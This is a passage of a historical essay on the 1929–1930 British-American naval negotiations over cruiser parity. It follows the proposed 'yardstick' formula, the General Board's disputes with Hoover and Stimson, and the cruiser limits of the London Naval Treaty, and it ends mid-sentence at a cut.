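Britain therefore gained from a low gun factor and the United States from a high one. If both navies had owned the same eight-inch tonnage, the gun factor would have made no difference to either. Similarly, the navy with older ships gains from a steep age discount, because it can fit more of them under a given total.

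The two sides' statements in 1929 mostly fit these incentives. MacDonald, whose Admiralty wanted dozens of six-inch cruisers, said one large cruiser equalled between two and a half and four and a half small ones. In a letter to Dawes, which Fanning also quotes, he called large cruisers "worth almost an infinity of smaller craft." If the small ships were new and displaced 4,850 tons, MacDonald's two numbers imply a gun factor between 0.46 and 0.82, well below Jones's 0.96.

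The August proposal set Britain's total at about 330,000 tons and the American total at about 300,000. According to Hall, MacDonald complained on 23 August that a margin of 30,000 tons was far too small for eight extra eight-inch cruisers, and he asked to see the American formula that had produced it. He recalled that Gibson's suggestion in April would have given Britain much more. If the Americans were using Jones's gun factor, it would account for only about 3,300 of the 30,000 tons, and the rest would have to come from the greater age of the British ships.

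The press expected weights closer to MacDonald's. The Taranaki Daily News' *Reduction of Sea Power* (1929), a New Zealand report based on the *New York Times*, described a conference on 14 August between Hoover, Stimson, Adams and members of the General Board. It predicted a "low valuation" for cruisers whose main job was to police the seas, compared with those useful in offensive warfare. This would have suited Britain and was the opposite of what the Navy's officers had recommended. The reporter may have guessed wrongly, or Hoover and Stimson may have been considering a more generous formula than their admirals were.

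American officers had rated six-inch cruisers much lower when they were asking Congress for eight-inch ones. In November 1928 Rear Admiral Andrew Long of the General Board explained to the House Naval Affairs Committee why he did not want 10,000-ton cruisers with six-inch guns. If one met an eight-inch cruiser of the same size, he wrote, "its chances of victory would be zero." Seven months later, Jones's formula valued such a ship at 96 per cent of its eight-inch rival, and the Board's formula of August valued the two equally. Braisted notes that Jones, who had championed the eight-inch cruiser for the American navy, now warned against underestimating the six-inch cruiser's value to Britain.

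These positions do not strictly contradict each other. Long was describing a duel between two ships, in which the eight-inch cruiser could use its longer gun range. Jones was comparing guns at normal battle ranges, and he thought that a ship with a short cruising range was worth more to a country with bases all over the world. He was also writing in confidence to his own government, so his argument was not simply meant for the British. Pratt's rates of fire support Jones too, and Pratt was much more willing than Jones to compromise with Britain.

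The age factors are also poor evidence that the Board chose its numbers only for American advantage. The American fleet of 1936 would consist mostly of new ships, so American officers had reason to prefer a gentle discount for age. The Board instead proposed a curve that halved a cruiser's value by the age of twenty, which would have let Britain keep more of its oldest ships than Jones's formula allowed.

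Bargaining probably helps to explain the gun factor, though it does not explain everything in the two formulas. The technical arguments allowed a wide range of values, and Jones and the Board both chose from the end of the range that suited the United States. The gap between 0.96 and 1 was too small to matter much. When the Board's secretary worked out an American allowance both ways on 11 September, adding the gun factor reduced it by half a cruiser. A factor of 0.75 would have reduced it by several cruisers.

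Jones's conduct at the London conference suggests that he did not regard eight-inch and six-inch cruiser tonnage as nearly interchangeable. In January 1930 the American delegation considered giving up three of the eight-inch cruisers the Board wanted (30,000 tons) in exchange for 35,000 more tons of six-inch cruisers. By Jones's gun factor, 30,000 tons of new eight-inch cruisers were worth 31,250 tons of new six-inch ones, so the exchange slightly favoured the United States. Braisted records that Jones opposed it. Jones told the delegates that the navy needed "cruisers of long range and greater power of survival," qualities for which his formula had no factor.

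## The negotiations from July 1929 to January 1930

### A yardstick without weights

Through the summer of 1929 Stimson and MacDonald bargained over cruisers in messages that passed through Dawes in London. MacDonald raised the yardstick in a handwritten letter of 8 July, which Dawes copied to Washington in *The Ambassador in Great Britain (Dawes) to the Secretary of State* (1929). (The published American records give his other telegrams the same title.) MacDonald accepted parity and the American plan to measure it with an agreed yardstick, and he wanted to move fast. He asked for an American naval officer to come to London with a proposed "stick" and settle it with a British officer. He expected little trouble applying it after that.

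Stimson replied by telegram on 11 July. He declined the plan for two officers because he feared it would cause conflict within and between the two navy departments. He wanted the governments to agree first on principles, including the three elements of displacement, guns and age. He saw no need to weigh protection, speed or living conditions separately because he thought they depended on those three. The weights could differ between categories, and he did not expect the result to be "a mathematical nicety." If London accepted the principles, he would send an expert or exchange views on the weights.

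MacDonald had written that the yardstick would reduce the "slightly different values in our respective national needs" to equality. Stimson agreed, provided the phrase referred to the characteristics of the ships and not the total strength of each fleet. Britain therefore could not cite its longer trade routes, as the Admiralty had in 1927, to claim a stronger fleet under the yardstick.

On 11 July he also suggested that each navy might move some tonnage from one category to another, using the yardstick to convert it. Two days later the General Board told Adams that comparing ships of different classes was unsound in principle. When Stimson listed the points of agreement in late July, he wrote only of comparing ships within a category and did not mention transfers.

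The yardstick soon mattered only for cruisers. In a letter that Dawes forwarded on 18 July, MacDonald defined parity in destroyers and submarines as equal gross tonnage. The Americans believed that Britain had completed fourteen eight-inch cruisers and had about ten more under construction or planned. MacDonald corrected this to fifteen built or building and three projected. He had slowed preparations for two of the three, and Price records that Hoover tried to slow some American construction in return. "We can do little now without the yardstick," MacDonald wrote, and he hoped that the Americans were hurrying with the formula.

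Stimson sent more principles instead, in a long telegram between 25 and 29 July that the State Department also published. He proposed the new 10,000-ton cruiser with eight-inch guns as the standard for measuring other cruisers. Navies would scrap cruisers at twenty years, destroyers at sixteen and submarines at thirteen. They would compare their fleets as of 1936 instead of 1929, which Stimson thought would "better accommodate the British situation." By 1936 any cruiser finished before 1916 would have passed the age limit, so the British total would fall without Britain having to scrap useful ships. If London accepted all this, he wrote, the only technical question left would be how much to discount for age and gun calibre. But the Geneva conference had broken up over a similar question, the value of the six-inch gun relative to the eight-inch gun.

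By the end of July, the British knew which factors the yardstick would include but not how much weight each would carry. Braisted notes that the Americans kept the weights secret all summer. MacDonald was still asking to see the formula on 23 August. The Americans sent him only the resulting ship numbers and total tonnages, and he could not tell from these how much of any discount came from age and how much from guns.

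It is unclear whether the Admiralty drafted a formula, as Dawes's procedure required. In April, Cushendun had thought that his government was investigating one to some extent. But in his July letters MacDonald wrote only of the American yardstick, and he asked the American officer, not the British one, to bring a proposal to the meeting.

### Stimson's target

In the same telegram, Stimson said he hoped the yardstick would help the United States reduce its authorized cruiser programme. He thought both fleets could come down to a "theoretical tonnage" of 200,000 to 250,000 tons in 1936, which he had roughly adjusted for age and gun calibre. He did not give the weights he had used, but they were probably Jones's, since the General Board had not yet submitted its formula.

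If the twenty-three American eight-inch ships averaged four years old in 1936 and the ten Omahas averaged twelve, Jones's formula would value the eight-inch ships at 211,600 tons and the Omahas at 51,400, a total of 263,000 tons. The United States would have to give up two eight-inch ships to get below 250,000 tons, and seven to get below 200,000.

Stimson's calculation also assumed that Britain would stop work on three new eight-inch cruisers and two projected six-inch ones. In another telegram in the State Department series, he told Dawes that MacDonald needed to understand that Britain would have to practically stop building cruisers until 1936 for the United States to obtain parity. Hoover was warmer in public, saying in a statement after MacDonald spoke in the House of Commons, also published by the State Department, that the two countries would now "cooperate as friends" in reducing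 armaments instead of competing as potential opponents.

### Sixty cruisers, then fifty

MacDonald gave Dawes and Gibson his idea of parity on 29 July, with A. V. Alexander, the Labour minister in charge of the Admiralty, present. Britain would have fifteen eight-inch cruisers and forty-five six-inch ones, and the United States would have eighteen eight-inch and twenty six-inch. He pointed out that most of the British fleet was already afloat, while the American one existed largely as a building programme. The only modern cruisers in American service were the ten Omahas, so the United States would have to build eighteen eight-inch ships and ten more six-inch ships to reach his version of parity, which MacDonald noted was an increase rather than a reduction.

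Price contrasts an American aim of about 250,000 tons with a British one of nearly 376,000. If the American figure comes from Stimson's telegram, it is in equivalent tons, while the British figure is in actual tons. If the fifteen British eight-inch ships displaced 10,000 tons each and averaged seven years old in 1936, and the forty-five smaller ships averaged fourteen, Jones's formula would reduce the British total to about 285,000 equivalent tons. The two sides would then differ by about 35,000 equivalent tons rather than 126,000 actual tons. These ages are assumptions, but any realistic ages would make the difference much smaller than it looked.

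Price also puts the difference between the two fleets in MacDonald's plan at 30,000 tons. For that figure to hold, the ten new American six-inch ships would have to displace about 9,550 tons each. At 7,000 tons each, the size the General Board later accepted, the difference would be about 55,000 tons.

Stimson rejected the proposal on 31 July, but Gibson thought Stimson had misread it. In a letter that Dawes forwarded in early August, Gibson explained that MacDonald had offered the figures tentatively, to start "the ball rolling." He reminded Stimson that in 1927 the Admiralty had sometimes demanded well over 600,000 tons, and that the new plan gave up all new construction, though not yet the replacement of small cruisers. Gibson described MacDonald as a "novice" who depended on the Admiralty for his numbers and so absorbed some of its opinions.

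What impressed Gibson most was a change of attitude. MacDonald and Alexander had said that they did not care how large an American lead in eight-inch ships became, whereas Bridgeman had bluntly refused to accept any such lead in 1927. Gibson thought that this offered the best hope of a settlement and suggested several ways to use it:

- Britain could scrap some of the cruisers it was building.
- Between 1931 and 1936 neither navy would replace small cruisers that became obsolete. 
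- Britain could replace its old small cruisers with ships carrying 4.7-inch or 5-inch guns, which would count as destroyers. The Admiralty needed many small cruisers for police work, and destroyers lacked the range and living space for it.
- The United States could have a considerable lead in eight-inch cruisers, partly through British scrapping.

Each of these concessions would have reduced the negotiators' reliance on the yardstick. Gibson wrote that such concessions would make it much easier to apply.

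Dawes doubted that the new attitude would last. At the meeting he had suggested that MacDonald's offer should read eighteen "or more" large cruisers for the United States and forty-five "or less" small ones for Britain. Alexander objected at once, and MacDonald encouraged him. Dawes had noticed that MacDonald tended to make generous statements before studying the technical difficulties. When the Admiralty and the opposition raised them, he would retreat too far, then advance again. Dawes, who admitted to being "technically ignorant" himself, read aloud to MacDonald Stimson's complaint that the prime minister showed no sign of understanding the figures, and MacDonald praised Stimson's understanding.

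MacDonald also had to consider opinion at home. The Greymouth Evening Star's *Naval Limitations* (1929) reported a speech by Stanley Baldwin, the Conservative leader and former prime minister. Baldwin did not object to delaying new ships while the other powers seemed ready to agree, but he thought it rash to tamper with the existing programme.

On 8 August MacDonald nevertheless reduced the British requirement from sixty cruisers to fifty. The Admiralty's official reason was the Kellogg-Briand Pact, although the pact had not changed since July, when the Admiralty was asking for sixty. Price thinks that MacDonald, after consulting the Admiralty, made the reduction because of Stimson's refusal. MacDonald again offered the United States a lead in eight-inch ships and repeated that the two governments needed a yardstick. The Taranaki Daily News understood that Britain planned only 30,000 tons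 of new cruisers to replace 70,000 tons approaching the age limit.

In mid-August the United States replied with a demand for twenty-three cruisers with eight-inch guns, its whole authorized programme, against fifteen for Britain. The General Board supported the demand in a report of 24 August, calling MacDonald's proposals "somewhat vague and incomplete" and repeating its argument about British bases and merchant shipping. Stimson told MacDonald that if the fifty British cruisers came to 330,000 tons, "we could go into a conference."

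In early September MacDonald asked for 339,000 tons instead and offered to let the United States have eighteen ships with eight-inch guns. The table lists the main proposals, with the General Board's figures of 11 September in the last row.

| Proposal | American eight-inch ships | American six-inch ships | American total (tons) | British eight-inch ships | British six-inch ships | British total (tons) |
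|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MacDonald, 29 July | 18 | 20 | about 346,000 | 15 | 45 | about 376,000 |
| MacDonald, 8 August | more than Britain | not fixed | not fixed | 15 | 35 | not fixed |
| United States, mid-August | 23 | 10 | about 300,000 | 15 | 35 | about 330,000 |
| MacDonald, early September | 18 | 10, plus 85,500 tons of new ships | 336,000 | 15 | 35 | 339,000 |
| United States, 11 September | 21 | 15 | 315,500 | 15 | 35 | 339,000 |

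The American total for July depends on the 30,000-ton difference that Price gives. The September totals are the sums of the listed ships' tonnages, counting each Omaha at 7,050 tons and each eight-inch-gun ship at 10,000.

MacDonald's September offer would have given the two fleets almost the same actual tonnage, 339,000 for Britain and 336,000 for the United States. This was surprising, because in August he had complained that a British margin of 30,000 tons was far too small. The American lead in eight-inch ships had since shrunk from eight to three, but MacDonald had estimated that one large cruiser was worth several small ones, so a lead of three should still have entitled Britain to well over 3,000 extra tons. The American ships would also have been newer. A yardstick that discounted for age and calibre would therefore have allowed the United States less tonnage than he was offering.

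The offer was less generous than it looked. Braisted notes that the Americans would have had to build 85,500 tons of six-inch cruisers to use their full allowance. At 7,000 tons each, that was twelve ships of a type the General Board did not want.

### Japan's share

MacDonald explained his limit of eighteen by pointing to Japan. Hoover had kept the Japanese out of the preliminary talks, although Dawes kept their ambassador informed. During the summer, MacDonald had warned that Japan would expect its fleet to grow in proportion to the American one. In September he argued that if the United States had twenty-three eight-inch cruisers, Japan could claim sixteen, one more than Britain. If the United States accepted eighteen, Japan's share would fall to thirteen, and he thought he might persuade the Japanese to take twelve.

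Price says that MacDonald derived these figures from the 5:5:3 ratio of the 1922 treaty, but that ratio would allow Japan only 60 per cent of the American number. These figures allow it about 70 per cent (sixteen to twenty-three, and thirteen to eighteen).

| American eight-inch ships | Japan at 60 per cent | Japan at 70 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | 10.8 | 12.6 |
| 21 | 12.6 | 14.7 |
| 23 | 13.8 | 16.1 |

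The objection fails at 60 per cent, because even twenty-three American ships would then entitle Japan to fourteen at most, one fewer than Britain's fifteen. MacDonald was probably assuming that Japan would demand a better ratio and get it, which was a reasonable expectation in September 1929. A New Zealand press report, *Naval Parity*, carried an analysis by the Daily Telegraph's naval correspondent, who wrote that Japan reportedly wanted a ratio of 5:5:3½, or 70 per cent, for ships other than capital ships.

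The same correspondent wrote that Japan had twenty-two cruisers totalling 212,000 tons and would have to scrap some of them under the existing ratio. This is right, since sixty per cent of MacDonald's 339,000 tons is 203,400. Seventy per cent is 237,300, which would let Japan keep all its cruisers and build more.

According to Braisted, MacDonald held that if the Americans insisted on more than eighteen eight-inch cruisers, Japan would demand a number that Britain, Australia and New Zealand could not accept. The General Board's later figure of twenty-one would have given Japan 14.7 ships at 70 per cent, practically as many as Britain had for all the oceans. Braisted finds no sign in the American naval papers that Jones or the Board seriously considered what Japan would ask for. Adjusting the gun factor would not have answered MacDonald's objection, because Japan would still base its claim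 on the number of American eight-inch ships, however many British six-inch ships the factor allowed in exchange for each one.

### The White House meeting of 11 September

MacDonald's September offer led to a confrontation between Hoover and his admirals. On the morning of 11 September the President met Stimson, Adams, Jones and the whole General Board at the White House. The Board's chairman, Admiral Charles F. Hughes (not Charles Evans Hughes, the Secretary of State in 1921), was also Chief of Naval Operations, the navy's senior officer. Price reconstructs the day from a memorandum by the Board's secretary, Captain R. L. Ghormley, which Price calls the only documentation of the meeting.

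Ghormley began by reading the Board's new report. In it, the Board accepted 339,000 tons as the standard of parity and asked for twenty-one eight-inch cruisers, two fewer than Congress had authorized. The Board also repeated that the government should not use a yardstick. Hoover observed that the Board had not used one to reach its figures. Jones replied that the Board thought MacDonald had abandoned the yardstick, and Braisted adds that the Board regarded the September offer as proof. This was a fair reading, since MacDonald had proposed nearly equal actual tonnage for two quite different fleets. Hoover and Stimson denied that MacDonald had abandoned the yardstick, and Hoover said that it was necessary.

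He asked Ghormley to use the formula based on displacement and age to calculate how many cruisers the United States needed to match the fifty British ones. Ghormley's answer was twenty-one eight-inch ships, the ten Omahas and five new six-inch ships. Hoover then had him add the factor for gun calibre. This reduced the number of new six-inch ships from five to four and a half and changed nothing else.

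The half ship suggests that Ghormley used a gun factor close to Jones's 0.96. If each eight-inch ship displaced 10,000 tons and age is ignored, the American lead of twenty-one ships to fifteen was 60,000 tons. At a factor of 0.96, Britain would need 62,500 tons of six-inch ships to balance this lead. The extra 2,500 tons is a little over a third of a 7,000-ton cruiser. A factor of about 0.945 would produce half a ship, so Ghormley may have rounded.

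Hoover then dropped the half ship and asked whether twenty-one, ten and four were the correct result of applying the yardstick to give parity. The officers said they were. At about 12:15 Hughes told the President that the Board had "completed its last study of the cruiser question," and left the White House.

The Board met again in its own offices at two o'clock to discuss what to do now that the government intended to use the yardstick. Adams soon arrived with Stimson's draft of a dispatch to London. According to the draft, the Board accepted Hoover's three numbers "as representing parity," with a total of about 315,000 tons. Adams asked whether the members had agreed to this. Hughes and the others said no, because they had understood Hoover to be asking only whether his figures were correct under the Board's formula.

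Adams went back to the President. By eight in the evening Joseph Cotton, the Under Secretary of State, was on his way to the Board, and Stimson eventually came too. The Board had drawn up a table comparing the two fleets under various combinations of age and gun factors. It now agreed that twenty-one eight-inch ships, ten Omahas and five new six-inch ships would give the United States parity. Cotton changed the telegram, and Hughes amended the Board's report and signed it.

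With the new six-inch ships at 7,000 tons, the American fleet changed in the course of the day as follows:

| Stage | Eight-inch ships | Omahas | New six-inch ships | Total tons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board's report, read in the morning | 21 | 10 | 58,500 tons | 339,000 |
| Displacement and age | 21 | 10 | 5 | 315,500 |
| Displacement, age and guns | 21 | 10 | 4.5 | 312,000 |
| Hoover's question and Stimson's draft | 21 | 10 | 4 | 308,500 |
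| Agreement in the evening | 21 | 10 | 5 | 315,500 |

Stimson's draft total of "about 315,000" fits five new ships better than the four that he listed.

Price found the first row's figure of 58,500 tons for new six-inch cruisers in the Board's report, next to a total of 315,500, which it does not fit. He suspected a clerical error for 30,000. But subtracting 210,000 tons of eight-inch ships and 70,500 of Omahas from 339,000 leaves exactly 58,500. The Board probably first claimed the same actual tonnage as Britain, which is what parity would mean without a yardstick. Hughes amended the report that evening, so the surviving version may combine a figure from the morning with a total from the evening. If so, the yardstick reduced the American claim by 23,500 tons.

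Hoover and the Board remembered the morning differently. According to Braisted, the President maintained that Jones, Hughes and one other admiral had confirmed the figures as parity under the yardstick. Ghormley wrote in his memorandum that they had confirmed only a calculation. He worked for the Board and had reason to record its side, but his version is consistent with what the Board had been writing since June. Its members thought no formula could measure fighting value, so they could agree that Hoover had applied one correctly without agreeing that the resulting fleets would be equal in battle. Hoover needed the yardstick to define parity and saw no such distinction. He told Stimson that he could not see "any cause for confusion."

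Price cannot explain why the admirals failed to make their position clear before they left the room, but suggests that they may have resented their minor role in the negotiations. The evening's agreement differed from Hoover's figures by only one 7,000-ton cruiser, of a type the admirals did not want, so the numbers could not have been their main objection. Jones's private opinion of the yardstick had not improved. Stimson later recalled that Jones had dismissed it as "camouflage" during the discussion.

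### Three ships

On the same day, Stimson cabled London that the experts now disagreed on one point. The Americans wanted three more eight-inch cruisers than MacDonald would allow, and the British wanted them to build about four six-inch cruisers instead. *Ships of War*, another New Zealand press report, quotes his announcement of 13 September that the two countries were ready for a conference and that the talks concerned only "a few thousand tons" of cruisers.

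Stimson was more worried in private. In a telegram of about 17 September, published by the State Department, he told Dawes that the difference might become "a serious gap" at the conference and that "grave developments" were still possible. He could not believe that the conference would fail to close the gap, but he would have preferred to settle it beforehand, and he blamed the timetable of MacDonald's visit for preventing this. He also feared that MacDonald's public discussion of the difference would help American supporters of a larger navy, who would resist any American reduction not made in return for a British one.

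MacDonald had suggested that the United States build the three disputed ships at 10,000 tons but give them six-inch guns. In a letter of 13 September he wrote as though Hoover had accepted this. Stimson corrected him through Dawes, explaining that the General Board saw no advantage in putting six-inch guns on such large ships and that twenty-one eight-inch cruisers remained the American minimum unless Britain reduced its own total. The Board's own formula had no gun factor, so the change of guns would not have affected the ships' value under it. Jones's formula would have reduced the equivalent tonnage of 30,000 tons of new cruisers by only 1,200 tons.

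According to Price, Stimson also gave MacDonald a political reason for the number, which was that the Senate might not ratify a treaty that the General Board opposed. Stimson and Hoover had wanted to keep naval officers in the background, but Stimson now used the Board's opposition to argue for three more ships.

The figures did little to advance Hoover's original aim of reduction. The Spectator reported surprise in Washington that the cruiser total was so high, and relief among supporters of a big navy. The existing programme and the Omahas came to 300,500 tons, so the new figure of 315,500 would enlarge the American cruiser fleet by 15,000 tons. With the same assumptions about age as before, Jones's formula gives the new fleet about 278,000 equivalent tons, well above the range Stimson had hoped for in July.

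Hoover responded with a letter proposing to shift the whole discussion towards deeper cuts. Dawes welcomed it enthusiastically on 19 September but did not believe the Admiralty could ever support it. To deny naval experts any power to delay decisions at the conference, he suggested that each of the five countries send a single delegate, such as Stimson or MacDonald, who would choose his own advisers. Dawes also wondered whether the threat of Hoover's larger reductions might persuade MacDonald and his experts to give way on the three ships.

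In that telegram Dawes wrote politely of the "loyal cooperation" Stimson was receiving from American naval experts, but he was much harsher in his journal, which Price quotes. Stimson had told him after the meeting of 11 September that the Board felt it was properly protecting the country's interests. Dawes wrote that the Board had no right to frame national policy, accused it of "impudent assumption" and "gross indifference" to its duty, and thought the President should abolish or reorganize it at once. He wanted Hoover to consult individual officers instead of "a cabal which foments insubordination." Price thinks Hoover probably felt much the same.

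### Pratt and the October visit

Hoover had already found an individual officer to consult, Admiral Pratt. On 17 September he and Stimson invited Pratt to the White House and explained the negotiations to him. Pratt had helped design the American plan of 1921 and knew the leaders of the Royal Navy from the First World War. Unlike Hughes, who saw Britain as a possible enemy, he thought war with Britain was impossible. According to Braisted, Theodore Roosevelt Jr. had apparently advised Stimson to find a senior naval adviser who sympathized with his aims.

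Pratt became chief naval adviser for the coming conference and could choose the other advisers with Stimson's approval. The Board then campaigned to have Jones recalled from retirement and added to the delegation, and the State Department agreed. But Cotton would not let the Board write the delegation's guidelines, because he thought the ones it wrote in 1927 had been too rigid to allow agreement. Stimson instead questioned officers individually, which in Braisted's view had the advantage of producing no embarrassing formal papers.

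MacDonald sailed for the United States on 28 September. Stimson had decided that MacDonald should bring a naval officer. Stimson saw dangers in this, but thought it would be worse if MacDonald could avoid commitments by saying he had no technical advice. TIME's *The Presidency* (1929) described Washington as still boiling with "naval and financial statistics" when the plans for the visit became definite.

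Hoover and MacDonald reached no formal agreement. In a joint statement they reaffirmed their faith in the Kellogg-Briand Pact, announced virtual agreement on the major questions of naval disarmament, and said that the London conference would end competitive building between their countries. Neither Price nor Braisted records any progress on the yardstick's weights during the visit.

Hoover and MacDonald discussed naval bases, a subject the General Board often raised. Hoover suggested that Britain and Canada build no more fortifications or naval facilities in the Western Hemisphere, and that the United States make a similar promise for the Eastern. MacDonald seemed receptive, but nothing came of the idea, presumably because the Admiralty objected. At about the same time, Adams asked the Board to endorse a statement that British bases in the Western Hemisphere were in no condition to threaten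 the United States. The Board refused on 8 October, arguing that the military value of places such as Bermuda and Halifax lay mainly in their position, whatever their condition.

MacDonald invited the United States, Japan, France and Italy to a conference in London in January 1930. In November Dawes told a dinner of journalists that only "a minor matter" of 30,000 tons of cruisers, out of 2,400,000 tons, separated the British and American ideas of parity, according to the Hawera Star's *Naval Parity* (1929). The comparison is misleading because the dispute was about the guns on three ships, which made up the 30,000 tons, and not about the size of the American fleet. MacDonald's September offer had allowed the United States about 20,000 tons more than the General Board was asking for. The Americans wanted the three ships to have eight-inch guns, while MacDonald wanted smaller cruisers with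 six-inch guns in their place. When the conference opened in January, the Americans still wanted twenty-one eight-inch cruisers and MacDonald still offered eighteen.

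## How the London treaty settled cruisers without the formula

### Three ships fewer

Stimson led the American delegation, which reached Plymouth on 17 January 1930. The other delegates were Adams, Dawes, Gibson, Dwight Morrow (the ambassador to Mexico and a confidant of Hoover) and two senators who could help a treaty through the Senate, David Reed of Pennsylvania and Joseph Robinson of Arkansas, the minority leader.

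According to Price, every General Board member Stimson questioned before he sailed told him that twenty-one eight-inch cruisers were the minimum. Rear Admiral Reeves said the eight-inch gun's range was "overwhelmingly superior", so a cruiser carrying it could drive off an attack before the enemy got near the battleships. Admiral Jackson argued from tradition, saying American ships had carried more and larger guns than foreign ships of their size since the War of 1812. Cotton had already given Stimson a political reason to discount this advice. In a July 1929 memorandum he wrote that the Navy needed the larger cruisers for a campaign in defence of the Philippines. He thought such a campaign was out of step with isolationist feeling at home, and that a fleet large enough to fight it would alarm Japan.

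In London the naval advisers argued again about shells, range and armour, which Jones had tried to reduce to one number the previous June. Van Keuren, the design chief, criticised the eight-inch cruisers as poorly protected. Pratt would accept fewer of them to get a treaty, but Jones would not, and he had opposed exchanging three of them for 35,000 tons of six-inch cruisers. Nobody seems to have suggested settling the matter with the yardstick. When Stimson remarked on its "futility" on 4 February, Jones replied that it had been meant only for specific programmes at a particular time.

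By 4 February 1930, Stimson had settled on a cruiser plan without using the yardstick. At a meeting with MacDonald and the Foreign Secretary, Arthur Henderson, he had worked out a plan for eighteen eight-inch cruisers, the ten Omahas and ten new six-inch cruisers. He cabled Hoover that day that only Jones still considered twenty-one eight-inch cruisers "essential". Pratt and all seven delegates thought that insisting on that number would greatly endanger the conference. Reed and Robinson cabled two senior colleagues on naval matters, Claude Swanson and Frederick Hale, asking them to prepare the Senate for eighteen.

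The cable probably overstated how united the naval advisers were. Price describes the staff as equally divided when the conference opened, and says Rear Admiral Long sided with Jones. The U.S. Senate's abstract of later testimony also lists two members of the London technical staff, Rear Admiral Pringle and Commander Train, as favouring the eight-inch ship. They may have preferred it but not thought the last three ships were worth losing a treaty over.

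The Navy lost no existing ships through the concession. The Evening Post's *Reception in America* (1930) pointed out that the United States would give up five of the cruisers Congress had authorized in 1929, all still blueprints.

### The option to copy the other fleet

Stimson announced the offer to the press on 6 February. According to *Stimson Satisfied*, a cable in a New Zealand newspaper, the United States would be 30,000 tons ahead in eight-inch cruisers, with eighteen ships to Britain's fifteen, and Britain would be 42,000 tons ahead in six-inch cruisers. Each country could also duplicate the other's cruiser fleet.

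Britain's total was 339,000 tons, which put the American total at 327,000. Britain could reach the American figure by giving up 42,000 tons of six-inch cruisers for three more eight-inch ships, and the United States could make the opposite exchange and reach 339,000. TIME's *Brutal Parallels* printed the statement as having Britain reach 339,000 tons by adding large cruisers, but Britain was already at that figure, so the magazine probably dropped a line. TIME reported that the idea was said to be Hoover's own and wrote that it might "prove the most important thing in modern naval history".

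Duplication avoided the need for a yardstick. If two navies have the same tonnage of each type, the gun factor cannot make one stronger than the other, whatever its value. A government that thought the other side had the better mix of ships could build that mix. But this reasoning assumed the same ships were equally useful to both countries. Rear Admiral Chase of the General Board told the Senate in May that duplicating ships to obtain parity was "fundamentally unsound", because the two navies operated under different conditions.

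The figure of 42,000 tons may still have come partly from the yardstick. In the American proposal of 11 September, which Ghormley had checked with the formula, the United States had six more eight-inch ships than Britain and 83,500 fewer tons of six-inch cruisers. The February offer reduced the American lead from six ships to three. Half of 83,500 is 41,750, so the delegation may have halved the September tonnage gap and rounded it, though the match could be a coincidence.

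### The agreement with Japan

The plan Stimson discussed with MacDonald assumed a ratio of 10:10:7 for American, British and Japanese cruisers. Both men knew that the Admiralty would not let Japan have 70 per cent in eight-inch ships. Reed therefore negotiated separately with Tsuneo Matsudaira, the Japanese ambassador in London.

Under the Reed-Matsudaira compromise, Japan accepted about 60 per cent of the American tonnage in eight-inch cruisers and 70 per cent in auxiliary warships as a whole, with equality in submarines. It would keep its twelve eight-inch cruisers and build no more while the treaty lasted. In return, the United States would not start its sixteenth such ship until 1933, its seventeenth until 1934 or its eighteenth until 1935. The final treaty also barred the United States from completing these three ships before 1936, 1937 and 1938 respectively.

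These delays mattered because the treaty would expire at the end of 1936. Japan's twelve ships totalled 108,400 tons, which was 60 per cent of the American allotment but a larger share of the tonnage the United States could have finished by then.

| American eight-inch ships completed | Earliest date | American tons | Japan's share of American tonnage | Japan's share by number of ships |
|---|---|---|---|---|
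| 15 | 1935 | 150,000 | 72% | 80% |
| 16 | 1936 | 160,000 | 68% | 75% |
| 18 | 1938 | 180,000 | 60% | 67% |

Japan would therefore have roughly the 70 per cent it wanted while the treaty was in force, and the Americans could cite a nominal 60 per cent. Japan would also have the number of ships that MacDonald had hoped for in September if the United States accepted eighteen.

Pratt did not mind the delays because he doubted that Congress would pay for the last three ships any sooner. Long objected that the United States needed no more six-inch cruisers and said he would rather have four eight-inch ships than five six-inch ones. If he meant ships of equal size, that preference implies a gun factor below 0.8. Long chaired the Board, whose own formula of August 1929 had counted a ton of either type equally.

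### What the treaty limited

The United States, the British Commonwealth, Japan, France and Italy signed the London Naval Treaty on 22 April 1930. Part III, which limited cruisers, destroyers and submarines, bound only the first three. The naval reference site NavWeaps reproduces the text as *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*.

Article 15 divided cruisers into two sub-categories, (a) for ships with a gun above 6.1 inches (155 mm) and (b) for all others. Price wrongly puts the boundary at six inches. Adams later told the Senate that almost every other delegation had wanted to divide cruisers by tonnage as well, with a small type of about 6,000 tons. The Americans resisted, so a navy could still build a six-inch cruiser of up to 10,000 tons, and designers later took advantage of this allowance.

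Article 16 set a separate limit on the total tonnage of completed ships in each cruiser sub-category on 31 December 1936. It also limited the number of cruisers with eight-inch guns.

| | United States | British Commonwealth | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Guns above 6.1 inches | 180,000 | 146,800 | 108,400 |
| Maximum number of ships in (a) | 18 | 15 | 12 |
| (b) Guns of 6.1 inches or less | 143,500 | 192,200 | 100,450 |
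| All cruisers | 323,500 | 339,000 | 208,850 |

Japan's allowance of six-inch cruisers is exactly 70 per cent of the American one. The American total is 12,500 tons below MacDonald's September offer, which also included eighteen eight-inch ships.

The treaty used the three elements of the yardstick that Stimson had named in July 1929, displacement, guns and age, but applied a separate rule to each instead of multiplying them together. A ship's largest gun determined which tonnage allotment it counted against, and its standard displacement determined how much of that allotment it used. Its age determined when the navy could replace it. For a cruiser, this was twenty years after completion, or sixteen if it was laid down before 1920.

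Every ton of a ship counted in full until the navy disposed of it. A fifteen-year-old cruiser used as much of the allotment as a new one of the same size, whereas Jones's age factor would have counted it at 70 per cent of its tonnage. This favoured the navy that still had most of its ships to build. Pratt told the Senate that Britain and Japan were already at their limits, while the United States could fill its allotment with the latest designs. Article 20 also allowed Britain to complete only 91,000 tons of replacement cruisers by the end of 1936, apart from those already under construction, so older ships would take up much of its allotment.

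Article 17 of the treaty let a navy transfer tonnage between six-inch cruisers and destroyers, up to 10 per cent of the allotment receiving it. Stimson had once wanted the yardstick to govern such transfers, but the article included no conversion factor, so they were made ton for ton.

Navies could not transfer tonnage between the two sub-categories of cruiser. In May and June 1930 the United States exchanged notes with Japan and Britain confirming that a navy could replace an over-age cruiser only within its own sub-category. The British made an exception for the *Effingham* class ships, whose 7.5-inch guns put them in sub-category (a), because they planned to replace them with six-inch cruisers.

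### The price of an eight-inch cruiser

Article 18 contains the treaty's only rate of exchange between eight-inch and six-inch cruisers. The United States planned to complete fifteen eight-inch ships of 10,000 tons each by 1935. For each of the remaining three, it could choose to build 15,166 tons of six-inch cruisers instead. The implied gun factor is:

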